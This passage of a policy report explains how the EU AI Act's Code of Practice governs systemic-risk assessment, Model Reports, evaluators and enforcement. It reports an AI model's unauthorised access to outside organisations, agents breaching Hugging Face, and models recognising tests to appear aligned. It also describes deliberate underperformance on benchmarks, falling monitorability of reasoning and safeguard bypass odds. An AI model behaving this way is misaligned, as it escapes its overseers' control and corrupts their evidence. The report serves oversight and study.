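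The Code lets signatories reuse earlier assessments that are still appropriate. They can also treat a new model as similarly safe to an earlier one, but generally only if it scores no higher on relevant tests and no other known difference raises the risk, so a clearly more capable model would not qualify. A trial like this takes months to run and analyse (the results appeared in February 2026), while companies release new models every few weeks. They will probably have to use quick tests for most releases and repeat the slow ones when the quick tests show a real increase in capability.

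### A cyber evaluation from 2026

Anthropic's September system card also reports tests for cyber offence, the scenario in which attackers use the model to find and exploit software flaws. Mythos 5.1 substantially outperformed Claude Opus 5, another Anthropic model, on Firefox 147, a test named after a version of the web browser, and on almost all the other cyber tests in the card. Anthropic concluded that Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 had the strongest overall cyber capabilities of any model it had released.

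The comparison with another model is good evidence of a difference in capability, because both took the same tests. It does not show how many attacks the newer model would make possible, since a browser on a test machine has no security team defending it and an attacker needs to do more than find one flaw. To estimate the risk, a provider would have to account for the other steps between finding a flaw and causing harm, including how quickly defenders with the same model could fix the flaws it finds.

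Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are one model in two configurations. Fable is available to everyone and has additional safeguards. Mythos is available only to vetted users, with looser safeguards in fields such as biology and cybersecurity. This arrangement began with an earlier version in June. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) explained that without safeguards, people could misuse the model's cyber capabilities to cause serious damage. The arrangement continued in November with Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

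The two configurations need different tests. Results from Mythos are the better guide to what the model can do, while tests on Fable show how well the additional safeguards contain it. Anthropic reported no evidence of a critical way around the safeguards of Fable 5.1, but the strength of that finding depends on how thorough the search was. The company also chose to block some harmless requests to leave a wider safety margin while it improves its filters.

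Evaluations need a separate scenario for vetted users with access to a less restricted version of the model, since one of them could misuse it or lose control of an account. GovAI found that biological evaluations have addressed these trusted-access programmes less consistently than ordinary public release. The same issue arises for cyber offence.

A cyber evaluation can also produce evidence about loss of control. In the same system card, Anthropic raised its assessment of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low". It attributed the change to greater uncertainty after recent disclosures of incidents involving models' behaviour during cybersecurity tests.

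## Judging systemic risk acceptable and reporting it to the AI Office

After evaluating the hiring tool's language model, the company that developed it must decide whether the model's systemic risks are acceptable. Under Commitment 4 of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, it may release the model only if they are. Under Commitment 7, it must explain the decision to the AI Office in a Model Report. Neither the Act nor the Code gives a figure for acceptable risk. The company writes its own criteria in a Safety and Security Framework ("the Framework"), a standing document that covers its models with systemic risk.

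### Risk tiers and the safety margin

The company must define risk tiers for each of the four compulsory risks. The tiers must be measurable and based on what a model can do, although the company may add propensities or estimates of risk. For any other systemic risk, it may use different criteria if tiers are unsuitable. The Framework must also outline the safeguards the company would need at each tier.

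For the laboratory scenario, a company might write something like this:

| Tier | What the model can do | How the company measures it | Safeguards before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives a novice little more help than the internet does | Below 60% on a written test of laboratory troubleshooting | Training to refuse dangerous requests |
| 2 | Substantially raises a novice's chance of producing a known virus | 60% or more on the same test | Filters that withstand skilled attackers, and strong protection against theft |
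| 3 | Replaces the rare experts needed to design a new virus | Success on design tasks that only a few specialists can complete | No release until the company has safeguards that it can show are sufficient |

At least one tier must be above the level the model has reached. Otherwise, a company whose model was already in the top tier would have no criterion for deciding whether further gains in ability were acceptable. In the Framework, the company must also estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its models has reached so far. A range of dates is enough, and the AI Office can use it to see roughly how long the company has to prepare the next set of safeguards.

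The company must add a safety margin to a score before comparing it with the line between two tiers. Suppose the new model scores 54% on the troubleshooting test, with a sampling error of 3 points. After earlier releases, outside testers with better tools got scores up to 5 points higher from the company's models than its own staff had. If both errors apply in full, the true figure is 62%, so a cautious company would treat the model as Tier 2.

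The margin must also allow for improvements to the model after the test and for safeguards that fail. If the company's case for releasing a Tier 2 model depends on a filter, the company needs to estimate what would happen if someone published a way to bypass it. That depends on how quickly the company would notice, how many people could use the method in the meantime, and whether another safeguard would stop them.

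A company can still release a model that reaches a higher tier, provided it judges each risk, and the overall risk, acceptable with the safeguards in place. If it does not judge them acceptable, or expects that they soon won't be, it must hold back, restrict, withdraw or recall the model as necessary, add safeguards and repeat the assessment. The same condition applies to further development and to the company's own use of the model.

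### Letting providers set their own tiers

The Code's recitals contain much of the case for this arrangement. Researchers are still working out how to assess and control these risks, so a rule that fixed one test and one pass mark could soon be out of date. For example, if every new model scored 95% next year, the test would no longer separate dangerous models from harmless ones. The company also knows its model and safeguards better than any outsider. Even Martino Lena, who criticises the present arrangement, thinks it overly optimistic to expect regulators to set fixed safety standards while the technology moves this fast.

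The objection is that a company that has invested heavily in a model also decides how much risk from it is acceptable. The company has to justify its criteria, but Martino Lena points out that it keeps discretion over what counts as an adequate justification. Two companies can also set different thresholds on different tests, which leaves the AI Office without a common scale. Commitment 8 provides a partial internal check. One way to satisfy it includes assigning risk monitoring to an executive who does not also run research or product development. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) gives practical recommendations on dividing these roles.

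The timing rules are looser than those for high-risk systems, whose providers must set their thresholds before testing. A signatory must confirm its Framework within four weeks after notifying the Commission of the model, and at least two weeks before release, but it may revise the Framework later, even after seeing test results. For example, a company whose model scored 61% could raise the Tier 2 threshold from 60% to 65%. It would have to give its reasons in a dated changelog and send the unredacted text to the AI Office within five business days, so officials would at least see the change and could then find out whether the company already knew the score.

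Martino Lena proposes that the AI Office keep a public list of the points where every provider must make a value judgement, such as when to stop testing. Providers would remain free to choose, but would record what they chose at each point and on what principle. This would make their decisions much easier to compare. A company could still openly make lenient choices, and the AI Office would still need its enforcement powers to deal with them.

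### How two companies reasoned in 2026

Anthropic's September 2026 decision on Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 followed the tier pattern. Anthropic found that the model could help with known weapons but could not replace the experts who develop new ones, which corresponds roughly to Tier 2 in the laboratory example. It required additional safeguards on Fable as the condition for general release.

OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra, another 2026 model, shows how much test results depend on smaller choices, such as how to score refusals. OpenAI trained Astra to refuse dangerous requests, so a refusal during a capability test could mean that the model could not help or only that it declined to. According to Martino Lena, OpenAI counted refusals as successes.

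Suppose a model receives 100 dangerous requests in a test. It answers 40 correctly, gets 25 wrong and refuses 35. The company could score this in three ways:

| Treatment of refusals | Score |
|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 40% |
| Leave them out | 62% |
| Count them as successes | 75% |

If Tier 2 begins at 60%, how refusals are treated determines the model's tier. OpenAI's choice may overstate what a model can do, but it avoids the more dangerous error of treating a capable model as incapable. The choice therefore acts as a safety margin, although Martino Lena notes that nothing in the system card distinguishes it from a purely technical decision.

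OpenAI's reliance on Astra's underlying alignment, meaning the model's tendency to behave as its developers intend, is harder to accept. The company reported that monitoring Astra's written reasoning had become more difficult and less reliable, but it released the model anyway, relying mainly on that alignment. Alignment is a propensity, and a model that recognises tests can appear more aligned than it is. Monitoring the written reasoning is one way to detect that a model recognises tests, so OpenAI was relying more on Astra's alignment just as it became harder to check.

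OpenAI also stated that it would not accept any further loss of monitorability. This limit is useful if OpenAI specifies how it measures monitorability and how large a drop would count. Without those details, an outsider could not tell when OpenAI had reached the limit.

### The Model Report

System cards are public documents, and companies decide for themselves what to put in most of them. The Model Report goes to the AI Office, and Measures 7.1 to 7.5 set out its contents:

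- **The model (7.1):** its architecture, training and abilities, its actual and expected uses, the versions on offer, and the principles and system prompt (standing instructions) that it is meant to follow.
- **The reasons for proceeding (7.2):** a detailed argument that the risks are acceptable, the safety margins, the foreseeable conditions under which the argument would no longer hold, and how the company made the decision.
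- **The evidence (7.3):** the risks identified, the estimates of each, all relevant evaluation results, and how the company ran and scored the tests and drew out the model's abilities. The company must compare the risk with safeguards in place against the risk from the fully elicited model. It must also describe its safeguards and their limitations, its security measures, and its plans for developing the model over the next six months.
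- **Outside reports (7.4):** any available reports from external evaluators and security reviewers, and the reasons for choosing those evaluators or for having none.
- **Wider changes (7.5):** anything about the model that alters the general picture of systemic risk, such as a new training technique or reasoning that people find harder to read.

#### The random samples

For each relevant evaluation, the company must include at least five randomly chosen samples of the model's inputs and outputs, so that it cannot present only the runs that support its case. It must also include any other run that materially affects the understanding of a risk.

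Five samples are a weak check on the scoring. If the company had wrongly marked 10% of the runs, the chance that the five would include at least one of them would be 1 − 0.9^5, or 41%. With 50 samples, it would be over 99%. The AI Office can ask for more samples, which would be sensible whenever a result is close to a tier boundary.

#### When the argument lapses

The conditions in Measure 7.2 are most useful when someone could observe whether they have been met. In the laboratory scenario, the company might argue that novices still fail at designing DNA sequences. It could then state that this argument lapses if a newer version of the model makes fewer than a stated number of design errors, or if a free tool that does the same work becomes available. A condition such as "if circumstances change significantly" would be too vague for anyone to tell when it had been met.

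If one of these conditions comes true, the company must update the report. Measure 7.6 gives other grounds for an update:

- the model's abilities or tendencies change materially, for instance through further training or new tools;
- customers begin to build it into different kinds of system;
- it, or a similar model, is involved in a serious incident or a near miss;
- new research undermines the external validity of the tests or makes much better tests possible.

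The company must finish the update within a reasonable time. If a deliberate change to the model prompted the update, the company must finish a new assessment and the update before offering the changed version. For its most capable models, it must also send an update at least every six months. It can skip the six-month update if the model hasn't changed, if it will release a more capable model within a month, or if the model qualifies for the exemption described below.

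#### Delivery to the AI Office

The company must send the AI Office its report by the day it releases the model, with no redactions except those that national security law requires. If the AI Office considers the company to be acting in good faith, the company may deliver the full report up to 15 business days late, provided it promptly sends an interim version with its reasons for proceeding. The company does not have to wait for approval, so customers may already be using the model when officials first read the full report. The public gets only a summary, and only where publication is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk.

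### Independent external evaluators

Under Appendix 3.5, the company must normally have qualified outsiders evaluate the model for each systemic risk, in addition to running its own tests. The outsiders need expertise in the risk, experience of testing models and good information security. They must not depend on the company financially or operationally, and the company must not control their conclusions. A fee for a single evaluation probably does not make them dependent, but a small firm that earns most of its income from one model company would be hard to call independent.

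The evaluators, like the internal team, must get suitable access, information and time. The company may not store or analyse their test inputs or the model's outputs without permission. This restriction makes it harder to train a model to pass the same tests next time.

The company doesn't need outside evaluators if the model is "similarly safe or safer" compared with one already assessed. It may also go ahead without them if it searched early and found nobody qualified, for example after a public call open for 20 business days. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it judges the risk. In the troubleshooting example, it might add more than 5 points to cover abilities its own testers could have missed.

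A signatory to the Code chooses its own evaluators but must explain in its Model Report why it chose them. Martino Lena reports that Anthropic did not give the UK's AI Security Institute access to Mythos 5.1 before release, and that a few days later Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedded third-party evaluators. The Code does not entitle any particular institute to access, so withholding it was not in itself a breach.

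After release, the company must also give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version of the model on the market and to the matching version with the fewest safeguards. It may not retaliate against evaluators who follow certain rules, and its disclosure policy generally may not delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days.

### The "similarly safe or safer" exemption

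Fully assessing every small release would take time that testers could spend on more dangerous models. Appendix 2 therefore lets a company compare a new model with a "safe reference model". The reference model must either have gone through the full process and had its Model Report delivered, or have been on the market before the Code was published in July 2025. The company must also know the reference model well and have no other reason to think its risks are unacceptable.

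The new model qualifies, for a given risk, if it meets three conditions:

1. The company foresees no materially different way for the harm to come about.
2. The new model's scores on relevant state-of-the-art, lightweight benchmarks are all lower than or equal to the reference model's, within a negligible margin of error.
3. No known difference between the models, such as a new tool or a weaker safeguard, could materially increase the risk.

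Suppose the company compares two models on three benchmarks relevant to biological weapons:

| Benchmark | Reference model | New model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological knowledge | 62 | 61 | −1 |
| Planning experiments | 48 | 47 | −1 |
| Designing DNA sequences | 71 | 74 | +3 |

The new model scores slightly lower on the first two benchmarks, but its score of 74 on the third puts the exemption in doubt. Its average is almost the same as the reference model's (60.7 against 60.3), but the second condition applies to each score separately. A small fall in general knowledge would not offset a gain in the one skill whose absence had been stopping novices.

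The 3-point increase could be noise if the benchmark has 400 separate questions, because the 95% margin of error for the difference is then about 6 points. The two models could be equally good, but the new one could also be 9 points better. A 6-point margin is hardly negligible, and the Code requires the company to add a safety margin for measurement error, so an imprecise test should count against the exemption. With 10,000 questions, the margin would be about 1.2 points, and the increase would almost certainly be real.

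The company's only remaining argument would be that the increase in capability is minor and does not materially raise the risk, since it may disregard such increases. It could try to show that the extra 3 points come from routine designs that free software already handles. If they come from the designs that novices usually fail at, the company should carry out the full assessment, including the outside evaluation.

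In this comparison, a lower capability score counts as evidence of safety, so the model company benefits from a low score, whereas the hiring firm benefits from a high one because its score measures how well the tool does its job. The model company can get a low score by testing badly. If it gave the reference model ten attempts at each question and the new model only one, the new model could look weaker despite being considerably stronger. Anyone judging a claim to the exemption should check that the company tested both models with the same tools and effort, and that the new model was not deliberately underperforming.

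The exemption applies to each risk separately, so a model could qualify for it on harmful manipulation but not on biological weapons. If a reference model later loses its status, for instance because an incident shows that its risks were unacceptable, the company has six months to find another reference model or complete the steps it had skipped.

### What following the Code proves

The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have confirmed that the Code is an adequate way to demonstrate compliance, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. Under the Code's own terms, however, following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance. A harmonised standard cited in the Official Journal creates a presumption of compliance. Martino Lena goes too far in describing signing the Code as creating one, because the AI Office can accept that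 a signatory followed the Code's steps and still find that it breached Article 55.

A provider that does not sign the Code must demonstrate compliance by "alternative adequate means", such as its own risk process and evidence that it works. In practice, these means are likely to be compared with the Code.

As of September 2026, the European Commission listed 21 signatories of the whole Code: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, IBM, Mistral AI, Aleph Alpha, Cohere, Black Forest Labs, ServiceNow, WRITER, Bria AI, Pleias, LINAGORA, Almawave, Fastweb, Domyn, Dweve, Open Hippo and AI Studio Delta. xAI has signed only the Safety and Security chapter. That chapter applies only to providers of models with systemic risk, so the number of signatories is a poor guide to how many companies follow it in practice.

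Meta declined to sign the code of practice in 2025 (Bertuzzi, 2025, *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*). Large Chinese developers such as Alibaba and DeepSeek are also missing from the list of signatories.

Bertuzzi wrote that signatories could expect less scrutiny and smaller fines. The Act gives some support for smaller fines. According to the European Commission's *Article 101* page, the Commission must take commitments made in codes of practice into account when it sets a fine. But signatories still face scrutiny from the AI Office, and OpenAI and Anthropic were among the first to receive questions.

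### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission, acting through the AI Office, has had formal powers over providers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. According to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the AI Office still prefers to begin with technical discussions and turns to these powers when discussions are not sufficient:

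| Article | Power |
|---|---|
| 91 | Request the provider's documentation and any other information needed to assess compliance |
| 92 | Evaluate the model, directly or through independent experts |
| 93 | Request safeguards, or request that the provider restrict, withdraw or recall the model |
| 101 | Impose fines |

According to the European Commission's *Article 92* page, the AI Office may evaluate a model if the information it has requested is insufficient or if it wants to investigate systemic risks, in particular after an alert from the scientific panel. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets the Commission demand the model's weights (the numbers that training produces), its source code and every level of access that the provider's employees have. The Commission can also make the provider switch off any logging that would record what the evaluators do, which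 makes it possible to test a model without revealing the test to the company.

According to the European Commission's *Article 93* page, the Commission can request safeguards against a systemic risk only if its own evaluation has raised a serious and substantiated concern. A poorly argued Model Report would not be enough, although it could be a good reason to begin an evaluation. In urgent cases, the implementing regulation also allows interim measures based on an apparent breach, including keeping a model off the market.

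Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the percentage sets the limit for any company with turnover above €500 million. Prighter's *Chapter 12 (Art. 99 — 101)*, a copy of the law, lists four grounds for a fine: breaching the Act, failing to answer a request for information or answering it misleadingly, ignoring a requested measure, and refusing access for an evaluation. The conduct must be intentional or negligent.

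#### The first requests for information

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026 (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). They went to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia (Borak, 2026, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*). Such requests can lead to a formal investigation but do not mean that the Commission has found a breach.

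Accounts of their content differ. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act enforcement starts with AI lab security requests* reports that the requests to the 30 or more companies concerned copyright, and treats the security questions to AI labs as separate. Mätzler, whose firm represents model providers in the EU, writes that providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about Article 55. His account of the August letters is probably more reliable, because his work brings him into direct contact with the process.

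Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) relays a Euronews report that the requests followed two incidents in the summer, the breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents and an Anthropic model's unauthorised access to three outside organisations. The AI Office had found the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technological sovereignty, said the requests covered security, external evaluation and the monitoring of how models are used.

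Legal experts dispute whether the Act applies to these incidents. Signatories to the Code undertake to manage risks throughout a model's life, including development before release. But a voluntary code cannot extend the law, so the answer depends on the Act.

On 11 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said that in extreme cases the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

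#### Embedded evaluations

The AI Office is also exploring embedded evaluations, in which evaluators work inside a model company instead of testing from outside. Its form for a workshop on using these evaluations for models with systemic risk includes a section on participants' experience of risk evaluation. Hungary has gone further by proposing to place EU safety teams inside the leading companies, according to Martino Lena.

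Embedded evaluators could see tests that a company started and then dropped, which might never appear in a Model Report. They could also check how hard the company's staff tried to bring out a model's abilities. Their independence would need protection, because people who work alongside a company's staff for months may come to share its assumptions. Article 92 already gives the AI Office a legal basis for employee-level access during a particular evaluation, but a permanent presence might need the company's consent or a change in the law.

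## Using application test results as evidence about systemic risk

The software firm has accuracy figures for its hiring tool, error rates for each group, and the results of its reformatting and hidden-text tests. The model company may be tempted to cite these results in its Model Report as evidence about systemic risk, since they come from a real product and are free to obtain. Customers and journalists make a similar but looser inference when they assume that a model that performs well in a demanding job must be safe.

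Application test results occasionally support sound conclusions about systemic risk, but more often they have no bearing on it. Some good results are a reason for more concern.

### Four questions to ask first

Neither the Act nor the Code has rules for carrying a test result from one set of duties to the other. A comparison of the two texts suggests four questions, though no authority has adopted them as a test:

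- Did the tester test the same thing, or did one test cover a finished system and the other a particular version of the model?
- Did the tester measure the same quantity, or was one result typical behaviour in the intended use and the other the most that anyone could draw out of the model?
- Does a higher score point the same way under both sets of rules?
- Does the harm have the same source, which could be an accident, an outside attacker, a person misusing the model, or the model itself?

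The hiring firm tested a whole product. Each CV went through a file reader, the firm's instructions, the model and the scoring code, and applicants could not ask the model their own questions. Assessments under the Code also cover model versions with few or no safeguards, which the firm never had. But these assessments take some account of the software around a model, so the two kinds of testing partly overlap.

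The firm also tested how well the tool usually does its job on ordinary CVs, because performance under the Act is measured against the intended purpose. Capability tests under the Code use elicitation to find the most the model can do, so a product's results give only a lower limit on the model's capabilities. Propensity tests are more like the firm's, since both concern what a model tends to do, although that tendency can differ between products.

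Scores can also point in opposite directions, as the exemption for "similarly safe or safer" models shows by favouring low capability scores.

Different sources of harm call for different tests. The firm tested for unintentional mistakes and for applicants trying to cheat. In a weapons scenario, the model works correctly and gives a dangerous person what they asked for. In a loss-of-control scenario, the model itself acts against people's wishes.

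Someone who finds a mismatch can sometimes fix it. If the firm tested a product rather than the model itself, for example, it can send the same CVs directly to the model and compare the results. A mismatch in the source of harm is much harder to fix, because testing more CVs would not show what help someone trying to make a weapon could get from the model.

The table applies the questions to three common errors.

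| Mistaken inference | Same thing tested? | Same quantity? | Same direction? | Same source of harm? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measured bias is low, so the model is safe | No | Only for tendencies, and in one use | Yes, for bias itself | No |
| Accuracy is high, so the model is safe | No | No | No, where the knowledge is dangerous | No |
| The pass rate is high, so misuse is unlikely | Usually not | No: an average against a worst case | Yes | No |

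### Low bias read as general safety

Suppose the improved hiring tool recommends 90% of the qualified applicants in group A and 88% of those in group B. This is good evidence that the tool now recognises qualified people about equally well in both groups. The result provides no evidence about whether the model could help someone produce a virus or break into a power company's network, because none of the CVs tested either ability.

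A much larger bias test would have the same limitation. BBQ, a public benchmark for social stereotypes, contains 58,492 questions. *Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi, Suriani and colleagues, 2025) found that none of them tests knowledge of weapons, offensive hacking or the ability to operate autonomously. A model could answer every question without bias and still be highly capable of offensive hacking.

### High accuracy read as safety

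A different firm sells a biology tutor. When it switches to a newer model, the tutor's share of correct answers rises from 80% to 95%. Pupils benefit, but someone assessing weapons risk should treat the increase as a possible concern, because a person trying to produce a virus also needs correct answers about biology.

The new model's improvement is more concerning if the test questions are about why a laboratory procedure failed and how to fix it than if they cover school genetics. Troubleshooting is closer to the help that a novice lacks, whereas school genetics is in any textbook.

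A poor result would not be reassuring either, because the tutor's instructions may confine it to the syllabus and allow only one quick answer. A model that scores 60% under those limits could do far better with more time and better tools. Application accuracy can therefore give reason for concern about systemic risk, but it can hardly ever remove that concern.

Even tests presented as safety tests can have this problem. Prandi and colleagues cite 2024 research suggesting that general capability and scale often explain high scores on safety benchmarks. For example, a model with more knowledge will usually make fewer false statements, so its score on a truthfulness test can rise even if it is no more honest. The added knowledge may also make it more useful to a criminal. Researchers call it "safetywashing" when a company presents scores that reflect general capability as progress on safety.

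To check for this, a tester could compare models of similar general ability and see whether the ones with extra safety training score higher. *Bench-2-CoP* classified benchmark questions and did not compare models' scores on them, so it is not a replication of the 2024 finding. The finding also predates current models and many current tests. It is a good reason to check what a safety score measures, but it doesn't show that any particular benchmark in use today has the problem.

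### A high pass rate read as protection against misuse

Suppose the hiring tool ignores hidden instructions in 99.9% of doctored CVs, and the model company cites this figure as evidence that its model resists manipulation in general. The firm tested only attacks by applicants who wanted a better score, so the figure doesn't measure how well the model resists people who want help with a weapon.

Even if the same rate held for dangerous requests, it would offer little protection against persistent users. If each attempt has an independent 0.1% chance of getting past the safeguards, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.999^n:

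| Attempts | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% |
| 100 | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | 63% |
| 5,000 | 99.3% |

One person with a simple script could make 1,000 attempts, and so could 1,000 people trying once each.

In hiring, a failure rate of 0.1% means about one error in every 1,000 CVs. Each error matters to the applicant, but it affects one person and the employer may be able to correct it. When someone tries to misuse a general-purpose model, a single success may be enough, since the user can keep the answer and pass it on. The expected number of errors is therefore the main thing the hiring firm needs to know, but the model company needs to know whether any attempt at misuse will succeed.

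The 63% is only an illustration, because real attempts are not independent. A model may refuse an identical request every time, which makes the chance of success lower than the formula gives. The chance is higher if the attacker learns from each refusal.

Even if 1,000 test requests produce no failures, the true failure rate could be as high as 0.3%, at 95% confidence. At that rate, another 1,000 independent requests would have a 95% chance of producing at least one failure. This calculation assumes that the test requests resemble those of real attackers, who will look for attacks the tester did not try.

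### What public benchmarks cover

Model companies often publish scores on well-known public benchmarks next to their safety claims. Prandi and colleagues tried to measure how far those benchmarks cover the abilities and tendencies that matter under the Code. They reviewed public documents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and Google to see which benchmarks the companies used, then chose five of those and one newer test. The six benchmarks contain 194,955 questions. Nearly 60% of the questions came from MMLU, a collection of exam-style questions in 57 subjects, and another 30% from BBQ.

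There were too many questions to sort by hand, so the researchers used a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. For each question, the model recorded which of 13 capabilities and nine propensities from the Code the question tested. A question could have several labels or none.

To validate the method, experts labelled a sample of 597 questions themselves. The researchers measured each model's agreement with the experts using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two judges agree no more often than they would by chance and 1 when they agree completely. Gemini scored 0.75 for capabilities and 0.82 for propensities, higher than the two other models tested.

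#### The results

On average, 61.6% of a benchmark's relevant questions concerned the tendency to hallucinate (to state false things as fact), 31.2% unreliable performance and 17.2% bias. The shares add up to more than 100% because some questions have more than one label. Each benchmark counts equally in these averages, so the 790 questions in TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, have as much weight as the 115,700 in MMLU.

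No question was about evading human oversight, self-replication or self-improvement, or autonomous AI development. Only five were about autonomy, 17 about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and 31 about offensive hacking.

Even the large categories contain less safety testing than their size suggests. Most of the hallucination questions are ordinary exam questions from MMLU. They have that label because a wrong answer to a factual question counts as a false statement. Many of the misalignment questions come from philosophy exams, and a model can do well on those by knowing ethical theories, however it behaves in practice.

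Prandi and colleagues also estimated how well the benchmarks cover each of the Code's four compulsory risks, but in doing so they made the kind of mistake they warn against. They put coverage of harmful manipulation at 88.2% because they counted all the questions on hallucination and bias towards it, although an accurate and unbiased model could be very good at manipulating people. Only 642 questions, or 0.3% of the total, concern the ability to manipulate, persuade or deceive.

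#### How far the findings go

The kappa scores are weaker evidence of Gemini's accuracy for rare categories than for common ones. Only 17 of nearly 195,000 questions were labelled as weapons questions, so a sample of 597 would probably contain none, and the experts could hardly check whether Gemini recognised them. But Gemini would have had to miss thousands of such questions for the overall findings to change.

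The choice of benchmarks is a more serious limitation. The researchers left out specialised tests of dangerous capabilities, including confidential evaluations by outside groups such as METR and Apollo Research and a SecureBio test that they had found both OpenAI and Anthropic using. They also left out coding benchmarks, which they judged to have little direct relevance to safety, although coding is a large part of AI research. The finding of zero coverage therefore applies only to six general benchmarks in 2025, not to everything companies test. For example, Anthropic's system card of September 2026 reports tests for cyber offence and assesses whether the model could help with biological weapons.

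The study supports the narrower conclusion that a provider can't show it has assessed systemic risk by citing scores on general public benchmarks, however many questions they contain.

The final Code lists 14 capabilities, one more than the researchers used. The one they did not use is the capability to cause persistent and serious infringements of fundamental rights, which is relevant to whether discrimination can itself be a systemic risk.

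### The dispute over discrimination

Some of the Act's negotiators and many civil society groups reject a sharp division between bias and systemic risk. The final text of the Code gives their view some support. It lists discriminatory bias and unreliable performance among the possible sources of systemic risk, and non-discrimination among the examples that signatories must draw on when they search for risks. It also lists the number of people who use a model, directly or through other companies' systems, as a factor that can create risk.

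#### From compulsory to optional and part of the way back

The first draft, from November 2024, included large-scale discrimination in its guidance on systemic risks, according to the law firm DLA Piper. The digital rights organisation CDT (2024) still complained that the list focused on theoretical safety risks at the expense of harms to rights for which there was already evidence.

In December 2024, the *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* made "large-scale, illegal discrimination" one of five risks that every signatory had to assess. Its two examples were the widespread use of models in high-stakes automated decisions and the transfer of discriminatory patterns from one model to many products. The category covered harm from a model's own tendencies and excluded intentional misuse.

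In the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), which the European Commission dates to 11 March, Oliver, Peukert, Samwald and colleagues removed discrimination from the compulsory list of systemic risks. They asked providers to select the systemic risks significant enough to assess further, but kept four compulsory. They moved discrimination to a long optional list with privacy, child sexual abuse material and threats to the environment, as Lazaro Cabrera, Caroli and Harris (2025) describe in *Human Rights are Universal, Not Optional*. Caroli had helped to write the Act as a European Parliament staff member, and Lazaro Cabrera and Harris took part in the working groups on the Code.

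Lawmakers who had negotiated the Act objected to the change in a letter to the Commission's Henna Virkkunen on 25 March. According to Fortune (2025), they complained that the draft presented mandatory duties as voluntary, including testing models for wide-scale discrimination. Eunews reported that they called this reinterpretation of the law "dangerous, undemocratic". The digital policy group CAIDP, which had taken part in the drafting, also objected to making rights risks optional. So did *Civil society's urgent warning* (2025), whose signatories include the 5Rights Foundation, ARTICLE 19 and The Future Society.

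The drafters dropped the distinction between selected and other risks from the final Code of July 2025. ALLAI, a Dutch organisation that contributed to the drafting, welcomed this in its assessment, *GPAI Code of Practice*, and concluded that the Code no longer treated fundamental rights as secondary. According to Agence Europe's *AI Code of Practice*, Members of the European Parliament Brando Benifei and Michael McNamara welcomed the text as a compromise but worried about how companies would implement it.

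ALLAI's conclusion is a little generous, because a signatory that has considered discrimination may still decide that it is not a systemic risk. Signatories cannot do this with the four compulsory risks. The Code's required outside evaluators test for the risks a provider has identified, so they need not test for discrimination if the provider has ruled it out.

#### What the definition requires

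Defenders of the third draft relied on the definition of systemic risk in Article 3(65). If that definition covers only risks specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, it excludes ordinary bias.

CDT's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) replies that recital 110 of the Act mentions harmful bias and discrimination, and that the Act treats systemic risk as growing with a model's reach as well as its capabilities. Lazaro Cabrera and colleagues add that the Commission can put a model in the systemic-risk tier partly because of how many users it has. It would be odd to count a model's wide use when placing it in the tier but then ignore the harm done through that use.

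These arguments show that reach matters, but a systemic risk must also be specific to advanced capabilities. Article 3(65) sets out that requirement separately and mentions reach as one way for a risk to have a significant impact on the EU market. A recital can help to interpret an article but cannot delete part of it. The negotiators' letter is good evidence of what they intended, but they wrote it after the law was in force, and it can't change the wording either.

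CDT also argues that discrimination can meet the stricter condition. It cites research on African-American English in which larger models interpreted the dialect more accurately but showed more prejudice against it. If that pattern holds in current models, the bias grows with capability. The Code treats such growth as a contributing characteristic of systemic risk. This supports CDT's argument but doesn't settle it, because a prejudice that gets worse in advanced models may still not be specific to them.

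Large-scale discrimination could also depend on advanced capabilities, even if the underlying bias does not. Employers let a model screen applicants because it reads CVs about as well as a recruiter. A cruder model might have the same biases, but few employers would trust it with the decision. However, employers already used simple keyword filters to reject people in large numbers, so a provider or critic who relies on this argument needs to show what the advanced model has changed.

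#### Whether other rules fill the gap

The drafters' other main reason was that different rules deal with these risks better, including the Act's own rules on AI systems, data protection law and the EU's laws on large online platforms. CDT's most persuasive point is its reply that a product can use a model with systemic risk without being high-risk itself. Suppose a shop uses such a model to sort customer complaints, and the model ranks complaints in one dialect as less serious. The sorting tool probably falls outside Annex III, so the high-risk rules would not require anyone to test it for bias. The Digital Services Act's risk assessments cover only platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, and many uses of a model involve neither.

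The hiring firm must meet the Act's rules for its testing data even if it trains no model, so CDT overstates the gap for high-risk systems when it writes that the duty to examine data for bias applies only if the same company provides the model and the system. The firm can also do more about bias that originates in the model than CDT suggests. It can't retrain the model, but it can change the model's instructions, rewrite its own scoring code or buy a different model.

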